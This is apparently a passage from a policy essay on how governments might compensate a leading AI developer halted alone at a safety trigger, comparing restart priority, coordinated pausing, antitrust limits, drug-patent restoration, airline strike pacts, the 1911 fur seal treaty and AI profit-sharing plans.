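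The remedies suggested for South Africa change different terms in the formula. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* mentions a proposed global fund to compensate countries that report outbreaks, which would raise C. The Economist's *The Omicron variant and travel bans are hurting southern Africa* argued for lifting the bans as soon as possible, which would lower D. A regulator could lower D for Alder by reviewing its safeguards promptly and ending the halt on the day Alder met the condition. If this cut the cost of the halt by $1 billion, Alder would need $1 billion less in compensation to report, without anyone having to fund the difference.

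### The economics of paying for legal change

Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether governments should compensate people who lose from a new law. They mostly had land and taxes in mind, so applying their arguments to AI developers means adapting them.

In 1967, the legal scholar Frank Michelman proposed a utilitarian test under which the government should compensate people who lose from a measure when demoralization costs exceed settlement costs. Demoralization costs are the distress of uncompensated losers and their sympathizers, plus the production lost because they, and others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less. Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to agree on payments, including payments to everyone with a similar claim. If both exceed the measure's net benefits, the government should drop the measure.

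Michelman thought that people can live with random losses such as earthquakes, but that they stay anxious and put effort into defending themselves if a majority can single them out. An AI developer could defend itself by concealing test results, for example. Several of his other considerations also favor compensating Alder. Its burden is large and unusual, and the benefit of stopping one company while others continue is uncertain. Michelman held that the claim to compensation is stronger when a measure's benefit is doubtful, because a government's willingness to pay shows that it believes the measure is worth its cost.

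Other considerations count against Alder. Its lost lead is very hard to value, which raises settlement costs. Michelman also asked whether the losers had enough influence to win concessions when the law was made, and frontier developers have plenty of influence. His test would probably support paying for costs that an accountant can verify, such as idle chips, but not for the lost lead.

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, studied how compensation affects what owners do before the government acts. An owner who will receive full value for a building has no reason to avoid putting it in the path of a planned road. They found that when the government's decision does not depend on how owners use their land, paying nothing is efficient and full compensation is not. An AI developer that would be fully compensated for a halt would likewise buy too many chips, since it would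 lose nothing if they sat idle.

A halt depends on what the developer does, because Alder's own training triggers it. Blume and colleagues found that neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient for such decisions, which fits the middle range in the reporting model. They also found a reason to pay more when officials ignore costs outside their own budget. A regulator that pays nothing for Alder's idle months may let a review drag on.

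Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the original result and argues that landowners invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule. But landowners in his model also authorize how much land the government acquires, and Alder has no such say over its halt.

The strongest case against compensation is in Kaplow (1986). *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* argues that the risk of a change in the law is much like any other business risk, and that markets usually handle it better than government relief does. Kaplow's *Transition Policy* (2003) illustrates this with floods. If the government covers flood damage, people build too much on flood plains. Similarly, if it compensates companies for a ban on a product that turns out to be harmful, they invest too much in products that might be harmful. By the same reasoning, if investors in frontier models expect to bear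 the cost of a halt, they will put less money into models likely to cause one, which is what the public should want.

Kaplow also thinks large companies with many shareholders need little protection from risk. A leader-only halt supports his view, because an investor who owns shares in both Alder and Birch will recover some of the loss on Alder from the gain on Birch. Alder's staff and founders are less able to spread their risk.

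Kaplow's argument has limits. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, summarizes it as applying where the legal change is desirable and insurance markets work. Someone who thinks a lone halt is useless can therefore accept Kaplow's economics and still object to the halt. Masur and Nash (2010) argue that the private market fails to insure against legal change. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, concludes that the law should change less sharply where people dislike risk and cannot buy such insurance. For AI, this might mean a shorter halt when a trigger is new, rather than a payment. Kaplow also accepts that abuse of power is a greater worry when the government singles out one owner or a small group, as a leader-only halt does.

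Kaplow's case against relief is also harder to defend if the government can learn of the danger only from Alder, because the prospect of an uncompensated halt discourages Alder from looking for it. Kaplow argues that companies will investigate their products if they expect to pay for past harm as well. But that works only if they have to pay for harm they didn't know about, as they would under a fine for any unreported crossing.

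If a government decides to pay, Kaplow's discussion of flood insurance suggests how. An insurer could base its payment on how high the water rises rather than on the damage, so that the owner keeps the full benefit of protecting the building. Similarly, a halted developer could receive a daily sum set in advance, regardless of how much it had spent on chips. Alder would then gain nothing by buying more hardware than it needed. But unlike a homeowner, who cannot make the river rise, Alder decides how fast to approach the trigger. The daily payment would therefore have to be well below what a day's halt costs Alder, and Alder should receive it only if inspectors find that it had taken proper precautions.

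## Restraining rivals and guaranteeing the leader's place at restart

A government can protect Alder's position by holding its rivals back, without paying Alder anything. Alder would still lose six months of work and income, but it would keep some or all of its lead. Part of the burden would shift to Birch and to customers, who would wait longer for better models. Anthropic's Appendix A instead protects a lead by letting the leader restart early.

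Restart priority is a guarantee that the halted leader may resume before rivals pass the trigger. No published AI proposal appears to offer this to a leader halted alone, so the closest models must be adapted from schemes designed for other purposes.

### Three ways to hold rivals back

The government could stop every developer as soon as Alder crosses the trigger. It could instead let the others train up to the trigger and hold them there until Alder restarts, or hold them there longer to give Alder a head start of a fixed length.

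In the lead-time formula, L + K − H, L is Birch's lag (4 months), K is Birch's halt, and H is Alder's halt (6 months). If Birch copies Alder's safety method, K is only one month, so without protection Alder restarts one month behind Birch.

A general halt stops Birch before it has crossed anything, which the formula doesn't allow for. If Birch stands still for G months below the trigger, it arrives there G months later, and the lead becomes

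L + G + K − H

If every developer stops for the same six months, G cancels H, and Alder keeps its four-month lead plus any time Birch has to stop after crossing. But G equals H only if all the developers restart together. If the regulator let Birch resume after two months because its model was harmless, Alder's lead would be 4 + 2 + 1 − 6, or one month.

Under a cap at the trigger, Birch reaches the trigger in May and has to wait for Alder until July, however quickly it makes its own model safe. The two companies then resume from the same point. The cap prevents Birch from overtaking Alder during the halt but doesn't guarantee Alder any lead afterward.

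A fixed interval guarantees Alder a lead. If Birch must wait until I months after Alder's restart, K becomes H + I − L and the lead is I months. The table assumes that under the general halt Birch installs Alder's safety method while training, so it doesn't need to stop again.

| Rule | Months Birch stands still | When Birch passes the trigger | Alder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | June | −1 month |
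| General halt | 6 | November | 4 months |
| Cap at the trigger | 2 | July | none |
| Two-month interval | 4 | September | 2 months |
| Four-month interval | 6 | November | 4 months |

The general halt and the four-month interval give Alder the same lead and delay Birch by the same six months, but Birch waits at different stages. Under the general halt, it waits well short of the trigger, and its customers get nothing much better until the autumn. Under the interval, it trains until May and then waits with a model as capable as Alder's. The public gets better products sooner, but thieves have two dangerous models to steal instead of one. Birch might also overshoot, because developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training.

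None of these rules affects Cedar, which passes the trigger in October, three months after Alder restarts. But a general halt or a four-month interval holds Birch until November, a month behind Cedar, although Birch was five months ahead in January. A government that fully protects its leading company may therefore give up its second-best company's lead over a foreign rival.

Under a cap or an interval, a delay by Alder also delays everyone else. If Alder took a year to meet the condition, a cap would keep Birch at the trigger for eight months, and if Alder never met it, Birch would stay there indefinitely. Alder's priority would therefore need an expiry date, perhaps nine months after Alder crossed the trigger.

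### Coordinated pausing

Of the three rules, only the general halt has a detailed published design for AI. It comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, which GovAI published in September 2023. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
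3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that set off the pause.

This is harsher than the halt in Alder's story because it reaches products that customers already use, so Alder would lose current sales as well as future ones. Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers plan for pauses by finding other uses for idle computing power and not promising release dates.

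Alder's lead depends most on the rule for restarting. Alaga and Schuett expect that if each company decides for itself when to resume, the others will want to do so before the developer whose model failed. G would then be smaller than H, and Alder would lose ground even though everyone had paused. An auditor or regulator could instead let them all resume at the same time.

The scheme comes in four versions. In the mildest, developers make no commitments, but they publish their test results and respond to public pressure. Under a pausing agreement, they sign a contract to have outsiders test their models, to notify one another of failures and to stop together, with financial penalties for breaking it. In the mutual-auditor version, each company signs separately with the same auditor, who tests all the models, warns the others when one fails and decides when work may resume. In the fourth version,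 the law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator decides on the restart.

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least. They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would benefit society and what companies might accept, and that governments should eventually require pausing by law.

They admit that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect. A company could break its contract and pay the penalty, or train its models to pass the tests. The model that auditors test may differ from the one the developer releases, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, and a developer that kept improving its methods during a pause could make a sudden leap afterwards. They guessed in 2023 that the worry about China catching up was overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build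 frontier models, a reason that now looks weak.

The problem most relevant to Alder is that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent testing and whistleblower protection to guard against this. A developer that is behind might also trigger a pause to catch up, especially if several auditors could each trigger one. Alaga and Schuett treat a pause that preserves someone's market position as an abuse of the scheme, so using a pause to protect Alder's lead would deliberately produce a side effect they feared.

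### Three years of talk about pausing together

No frontier developer appears to have signed an agreement to pause. Alaga and Schuett wanted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, to require its members to commit to pausing. The agreement the Forum announced in March 2025 was to share information. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year, but only those already released.

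Interest revived in 2026. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. The institute added that somebody must specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges. Alaga and Schuett had offered options for each.

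By September the companies were publicly discussing a slowdown. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, the law against restricting competition. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for one. The next day its policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued on September 18, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

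AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic did make in 2026 come closest to the voluntary version, since each company decided for itself.

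### Why competitors can't simply agree to stop

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds per se, meaning without hearing the companies' reasons, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. A pause is, on its face, an agreement to limit output.

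Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses the four versions of coordinated pausing under antitrust law. A company that truly decides for itself to pause runs little risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A pausing contract carries considerable risk of being held automatically illegal. The mutual auditor is easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failed test would still suppress another company's output. A legally required pause does not violate antitrust law.

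Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defense. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it had banned its members from bidding against one another on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward an AI pause, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the deal. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss. The arrangements that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for defecting, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

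The consumers' suit relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the responses to it as acceptance, and say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. Their case is difficult because companies may lawfully watch and imitate one another without agreeing to anything. Working together for several weeks looks more like an agreement than imitation does, but much depends on what the companies were working on.

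A private promise to let the leader restart first would probably be riskier than a pause. If Birch agreed to hold back its next model until Alder had been at work for four months, the two companies would be deciding who reached the market first. Safety would be a weak excuse, because Birch would still be waiting after its model was safe.

OpenAI's charter similarly commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks this could become an illegal agreement once OpenAI worked out the details with the other project, though the clause is so vague that it may never take effect.

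Felstead's preferred solution is legislation. Companies that stop because a statute obliges them to are not conspiring, and the same should hold for a statute that made Birch wait for Alder. As Congress may not act soon, he also proposes smaller changes:

- **Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees joint research ventures a hearing under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add an exception for pauses tied to specific safety triggers, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review.
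- **Safety information.** A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cybersecurity threats without antitrust liability. Felstead supports a similar exemption for the risks of frontier models.
- **Official guidance.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead wants new ones that protect safety work. Companies could meanwhile ask the department whether it would sue over a particular plan.

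These changes would make it less dangerous for competitors to cooperate, but none of them would give Alder priority. An exemption for safety information would even reduce its lead by helping Birch copy Alder's method.

The government has sent mixed signals about them. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for views on new guidance, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create clear safe harbors for work on AI safety. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division warned AI companies about unlawful collaboration. The department can move quickly. ProMarket notes that it approved several joint efforts among medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic. But its approval would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

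### Giving drug companies their time back

The best-known law that restores time lost to safety rules applies to drug patents. A company usually patents a drug early, then spends years running clinical trials and waiting for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review the results, while the patent runs down. The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984 (the Hatch-Waxman Act) lets the company extend the patent by half the time it spent on clinical trials plus all the time the FDA spent on review.

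The act counts only time after the patent is granted and gives no credit for periods when the company did not work diligently. The extension cannot exceed five years or leave the drug with more than 14 years of protection after approval. A company that spent six years on trials and two waiting for the FDA would earn five years, three for the trials and two for the review. If its patent still had 11 years to run at approval, the extension would be only three years, to stay within the 14-year limit.

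Patients and insurers pay high prices for the extra years, while makers of cheap generic copies wait. But the same act made it much easier to sell generics afterwards. Their makers no longer had to repeat the clinical trials, only to show that the copy was equivalent. They could also prepare their applications before the patent expired. The Congressional Budget Office found that generics rose from 19 percent of prescription drug sales by volume in 1984 to 43 percent in 1996.

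Suppose a halt law borrowed these rules, and Alder spent four months making its model safe and two waiting for the regulator. Alder would earn a credit of four months (2 + 2). If Birch had to wait those four months on top of the one month it needed anyway, K would be 5 and Alder would restart three months ahead. With the credit capped at two months, K would be 3 and Alder would restart one month ahead, a modest improvement on restarting a month behind.

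The comparison has a serious weakness, because restart priority would restrict Birch more than patent law restricts a rival drug company. A drug patent blocks copies of one invention, but a competitor with a different drug for the same disease can sell it once the FDA approves it. Restart priority would hold Birch back even if its model is entirely its own work.

### The seabed miners' place in the queue

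In 1982 the United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea had to decide how to treat early investors in seabed mining. Several governments and international consortia had spent heavily searching the deep Pacific for nodules, lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The new treaty would put that seabed under an international authority, and the investors feared losing the sites they had found.

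The conference offered them a bargain in Resolution II. To qualify as a pioneer investor, most applicants had to have spent at least $30 million by the start of 1983, a tenth of it on surveying and evaluating a specific area. Developing countries had two more years. A pioneer received the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Bangladesh. When mining began, it would also have priority over every other applicant for permission to produce, except the Enterprise, the authority's own mining company.

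In return, pioneers had to find enough seabed for two mines and let the authorities reserve one of the sites for the Enterprise and developing countries. They also had to give up half of their own area in stages over eight years, train other people's staff and keep spending on exploration. Latecomers lost access to some of the best sites. Developing countries had to accept that investors, mostly from richer states, would get a head start on a resource the UN had declared the common heritage of mankind.

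India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union registered pioneer areas in 1987. The United States stayed out of the treaty and licensed companies under its own law, much as Cedar's government might ignore a halt. Forty years after the conference, nobody had begun commercial mining of the nodules, so the priority in production had never been used. The case is therefore weak evidence of how priority works in practice, but it shows that governments can agree on priority when it comes with duties.

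The conditions could be adapted for Alder, which might keep its priority only if it handed over its safety method, opened its model to outside testers and kept working toward restarting. The entry requirement is also worth copying. Any investor that had spent enough by the deadline could qualify, so none gained much by being first.

### What priority does to the race and the regulator

Restart priority could keep the same company in front for years. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called it "a blessing" that one lab's model overtakes another's every week. A cap at the trigger would interrupt this overtaking for the length of the halt, and then everyone would restart from the same level. A fixed interval would do more damage, especially if the law set a new trigger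 every year and protected the leader each time. Birch could then overtake only between triggers, even if it had better engineers.

Priority may also reward the company closest to danger. If Alder crosses a week before Birch, a four-month interval would turn that one-week lead into a four-month lead, giving both companies a strong reason to rush to the trigger. A cap would not create that incentive. Making Birch stop for exactly as long as Alder did would preserve only the one-week lead. This is the fairest form of priority for the leader, but Birch would stand idle for five months after its own model was safe.

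The effect on the regulator is less obvious and perhaps more worrying. Without protection for Alder, Birch benefits from every extra month that Alder is halted, so it would tell the regulator about any weakness it saw in Alder's safety case. Under a cap or an interval, Birch can't move until Alder does, so it would join Alder in demanding an early release. The regulator would lose its best-informed critic and face pressure from the whole industry and from politicians watching Cedar.

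Drug law suggests one way to relieve the pressure. The Hatch-Waxman Act gives companies full credit for the time the FDA takes, so they lose less from a slow review. Companies still wanted faster decisions, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge them fees in exchange for working to deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before those deadlines had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. For AI, releasing Birch on a date that did not depend on Alder's restart would probably be safer. Alder would be less certain of its place, but Birch would have no reason to lobby for Alder's release.

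### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a powerful company shapes the rules to protect itself rather than the public. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, a July 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the consultant Eric Miller accuses Amodei of seeking this through mandatory testing, compliance rules and limits on openly available models. He argues that Anthropic can afford to comply and "a ten-person start-up cannot".

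After the September essay, the charge came from several political directions. The conservative Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that companies stop pretending antitrust law must be suspended so that they can "form a cartel". On the left, Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the reception outside Anthropic was still "chilly" after the November essay.

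Amodei replies that Anthropic has always argued for regulation, even when this led to accusations of capture, and that it set out to reduce risk across the whole industry. This answers a charge of bad faith, but in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues instead that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, however sincere the concerns are. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, and concludes that outside monitoring needs serious government penalties behind it, as in banking. Karpf therefore wants tougher rules written by somebody else, while Miller wants fewer rules altogether.

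The charge of capture is weak against a leader-only halt, which hurts the leading company more than anyone else. Miller's start-up would also be far from triggering a halt, though it might still have to pay for tests. Capture can also weaken rules, and Alaga and Schuett worry that developers will lobby for weaker pausing requirements.

The charge is much stronger against restart priority, which would use the law to hold back the leader's competitors. Amodei does not appear to have asked for such priority. If he did, Congress would have good reason to ask whether a cap at the trigger would be enough, and to let someone other than Anthropic set the length of any interval.

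Miller compares capture to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps generics off the market. The Hatch-Waxman Act instead made approval cheaper for generics, while restoring some of the patent time that brand-name companies had lost during regulatory review. A halt law could likewise grant Alder its protected months only if Alder shared its safety method with every other developer. Birch would still have to wait, but a start-up two years behind would reach the trigger long after Alder's priority had expired, with much of the safety work already done.

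## Giving the halted developer a share of revenue or benefits

A government could let Birch carry on during the halt and make it pay Alder part of what it earns in that time. Restart priority, by contrast, protects Alder by holding Birch back. Under revenue sharing, customers would get Birch's better models on time, and Alder would get money in place of its lost lead. Nobody appears to have proposed this for an AI developer halted alone. The closest comparisons come from airlines, seal hunting and plans to share AI profits with the world, and all of them need adapting.

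### All revenue, or only the extra

Suppose a six-month halt costs Alder $3 billion in profit, and its rivals gain a total of $2 billion as customers switch. If Alder received the whole gain, it would still be $1 billion short. Nobody gains that $1 billion, because some of Alder's chips sit idle and some customers buy less AI instead of switching. The shortfall is larger if some customers switch to Cedar, which is outside the rule. If Cedar makes a quarter of the $2 billion, the government can collect only $1.5 billion.

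A share of all revenue could raise more. If the rivals covered by the rule took in $40 billion during the halt, 5 percent would come to $2 billion, and 7.5 percent would cover Alder's entire loss. Auditors could check the figures fairly easily. But at 7.5 percent the rivals would pay $1 billion more than they gained, and a company that won none of Alder's customers would pay at the same rate as one that won most of them.

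Charging rivals only for their extra revenue is fairer, but it requires estimating what they would have earned without the halt, which in AI is close to guesswork. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz called that poor. Suppose Birch's revenue rises from $10 billion to $16 billion in the first quarter of Alder's halt. The halt brought Birch $1.5 billion if its revenue would have grown 45 percent anyway, or $3 billion if it would have grown 30 percent. Both forecasts are reasonable, but the second doubles Birch's bill. Birch could also spend the extra money on chips and report no extra profit, and customers who switched in February might stay for years after the halt ends.

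In 1958, when a strike shut down Capital Airlines, five other U.S. airlines agreed to add flights on its routes and give Capital what they earned from its displaced passengers, minus operating expenses. Time's *Aviation United Front* predicted that the payments would cover Capital's loss of $50,000 a day. The competitors' gain was easier to measure than it would be in AI, because Capital's passengers had only a few other airlines to choose from on each route.

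The airlines later added payments based on the grounded line's normal expenses, regardless of how much the other airlines had gained. Time reported that Northwest, which strikes had shut down about one day in ten since 1960, collected enough during one strike to make a profit. The pilots' union saw the pact as a way for airlines to outlast strikes and keep wages low, and ALPA's *Legislative and Political Report* describes how the union got Congress to make the pact unworkable when it deregulated the industry. Under current American law, set out in OpenJurist's *49 USC 42111*, payments can't exceed 60 percent of direct operating expenses, last more than eight weeks, or cover losses from the first 30 days of a strike.

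Northwest's profit illustrates the risk of paying Alder too much. In the earlier reporting example, where a halt also cost $3 billion, any payment above $1.75 billion gave Alder a reason to skip its precautions. Paying Alder the rivals' whole gain of $2 billion would exceed that threshold.

### Swapping shares before anyone is ahead

Developers could exchange shares in their companies before anyone knows who will cross the trigger first, so that they don't have to measure the gain. When Alder halts, its shares fall and its rivals' shares rise, so people who own both recover part of the loss without having to prove what caused it.

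Treat the rivals as one company, Birch, worth as much as Alder when the deal is made. If the two groups of owners swap a fraction s of their shares, Alder's original owners bear only 1 − s of its $3 billion loss and receive s of Birch's $2 billion gain. In billions of dollars, their result is

−3(1 − s) + 2s = 5s − 3

| Fraction swapped | Alder's original owners | Birch's original owners |
|---|---|---|
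| None | −$3 billion | +$2 billion |
| 10% | −$2.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| 20% | −$2 billion | +$1 billion |
| 40% | −$1 billion | nothing |
| 50% | −$0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

Swapping 40 percent of the shares gives the same result as handing over the whole gain. Less than half is enough because Birch's owners give up part of their gain and also take on part of Alder's loss. No swap recovers the missing billion, but a 50 percent swap splits it equally between the two groups of owners.

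The owners have to agree on what each company is worth at the start, which is difficult when both are growing quickly. They also have to agree early, because once everyone expects Alder to cross first, Birch's owners will want a discount on Alder's shares to make up for the coming halt.

A swap between shareholders also gives Alder no cash, and it still has to pay for its chips and staff. If the company held the Birch shares, it could sell some of them during the halt. Investors who own shares in both companies don't need a swap, and some developers already have a stake in a competitor, as Google has in Anthropic. Founders and employees would gain the most from a swap.

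### The fur seal treaty of 1911

The best-documented case of paying people to stop an activity by giving them a share of what others earn from it is fur seal hunting in the North Pacific. Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea and come ashore to breed on a few islands. The largest herd bred on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States acquired with Alaska in 1867, and smaller ones bred on Russian and Japanese islands. Overhunting on the Pribilofs began long before the American purchase. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1961), hunters took two million seals in the 48 years after a Russian navigator found the islands in 1786, until the Russian government stepped in.

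Hunters on land could pick out young males that the herd could spare, but hunting from ships, called pelagic sealing, killed breeding females as well, so the herd shrank. *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the American Journal of International Law, recounts nearly two decades of attempts to stop it. In 1893 an international tribunal in Paris ruled that the United States had no authority over foreign sealers on the high seas. The tribunal imposed a closed season and a 60-mile protected zone around the Pribilofs, but only on British and American ships. In 1897 Congress banned Americans from pelagic sealing altogether, while Canadians, who sailed under the British flag, continued. Japanese ships, which the tribunal's rules did not bind, arrived in 1901, and soon 30 to 50 of them were hunting in the Bering Sea each year. The United States had stopped alone, and a competitor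 outside the rules had moved in, as Cedar would.

Britain wanted the Canadian sealers to receive cash if they gave up the business. The United States refused to buy out a trade that no longer made money and would eventually wipe out the seals it depended on. The United States instead offered Britain a share of the skins taken on land, and Britain accepted.

The four governments signed the treaty on July 7, 1911, and banned pelagic sealing in the North Pacific for at least 15 years, except by indigenous hunters who used canoes and no firearms. According to NOAA's *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911), the United States and Russia each had to deliver 15 percent of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and another 15 percent to Japan. Japan had to deliver 10 percent of its skins to each of the other three. The United States, Russia and Japan therefore each kept 70 percent of their skins.

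The United States could stop the killing on land whenever the herd needed it, which could have made Canada's and Japan's 15 percent shares worthless. The treaty therefore set minimum compensation. The United States paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each at the start and recovered the money by keeping some of their skins, so the editorial calls the payment "in effect merely a loan". Britain and Japan were each due at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in a year without killing. The United States could also recover the $10,000 payments, with 4 percent interest. If the herd fell below 100,000, the United States could suspend the killing and owe nothing.

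Congress soon used this right and stopped commercial killing on the Pribilofs for five years from 1912. The herd had dwindled to the low hundreds of thousands, but official estimates put it above a million by the 1930s. The ban at sea was probably the main reason, but because killing on land also paused, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The treaty lasted almost twice its minimum term. Japan complained that the seals were harming its fisheries and gave notice on October 23, 1940, according to UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia*. The Marine Mammal Commission says the treaty ended exactly a year later. After the war, the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* banned pelagic sealing again.

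Several of the treaty's terms would suit AI. The treaty divided all the skins, which officials could count on a beach, so nobody had to estimate how many extra seals the ban had saved. A halted developer would also need a minimum payment, because Birch might cut its prices and make no profit, and an advance payment, because Alder's chip bills arrive every month. The governments also closed their markets to skins taken at sea, which made it harder for outsiders to profit from the ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a similar idea, in which states that meet agreed standards would restrict trade in AI products with states that don't. Such a restriction might be the only way to make Cedar pay for anything.

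The main difference is that the sealing halt itself produced the money for compensation. When the Canadians and Japanese stopped, the herd grew, so a 15 percent share became worth more every year and the owners of the islands could easily afford it. Alder's halt makes the world safer, but it doesn't make Birch's models more valuable, and the companies together end up $1 billion worse off. The treaty also rewarded the last countries to stop, whereas Alder would be the first. The United States and Russia had already banned their own people from pelagic sealing before they agreed to share skins with Canada and Japan. The skins went to governments, and the treaty didn't require them to compensate the sealers who had lost their livelihoods. If a similar treaty compensated the United States for halting Alder, the government might not pass the money on to Alder.

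### Plans to share AI profits with everyone

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits has the money going elsewhere. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise, before any of them is close to enormous profits, to donate part of such profits for the benefit of humanity. The rate depends on the company's profit as a fraction of the whole world's output:

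| Slice of profit, as a fraction of world output | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that promises to share very large profits. It earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion for that year. Because such profits are unlikely, the promise costs little when the company makes it. Assuming a 1 percent chance of reaching them, they valued the commitment at about $649 million, roughly 60 percent more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in 2015.

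As it stands, the clause would do nothing for Alder. World output is now above $100 trillion, so a company owes nothing until it earns more than about $100 billion a year, and an extra $2 billion would leave Birch far below that threshold. To help a halted leader, the clause would have to take effect at the halt, apply from the first dollar, name a competitor as the recipient and require payment within months.

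The legal argument for the clause would also have to change. O'Keefe and colleagues think American directors are allowed to sign it because courts let companies give to charity and because the expected cost is low. A payment to Alder is not charity, and the chance that some developer will be halted is much higher than 1 percent. Birch's directors could better defend the clause as insurance, since Birch might be the one that has to stop, but this defense works only while the race is close enough for them to believe that could happen.

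Companies might also back out. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and OpenAI's history suggests that even a sincere promise can weaken as large profits become more likely. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) noted in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that by 2025 OpenAI was planning to abandon the cap to attract investors. A share swap is safer in this respect because the companies have already exchanged the shares.

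Dennis and colleagues survey a wider set of plans, in which countries or companies would share computing power, access to AI systems, or money. For example, a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The intended recipients are mostly poorer countries, but some of the motives are strategic. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that a US-led coalition share benefits with member states to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". This comes closest to paying a halted leader, since the recipients have accepted limits on what they build. But under this proposal the leading country pays those behind it, whereas Alder would need its followers to pay it. A scheme that also made Chinese companies pay an American one seems unlikely, since rivalry between the two countries strongly affects who gets the benefits of AI, according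 to *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025).

### Alder's owners or everyone else

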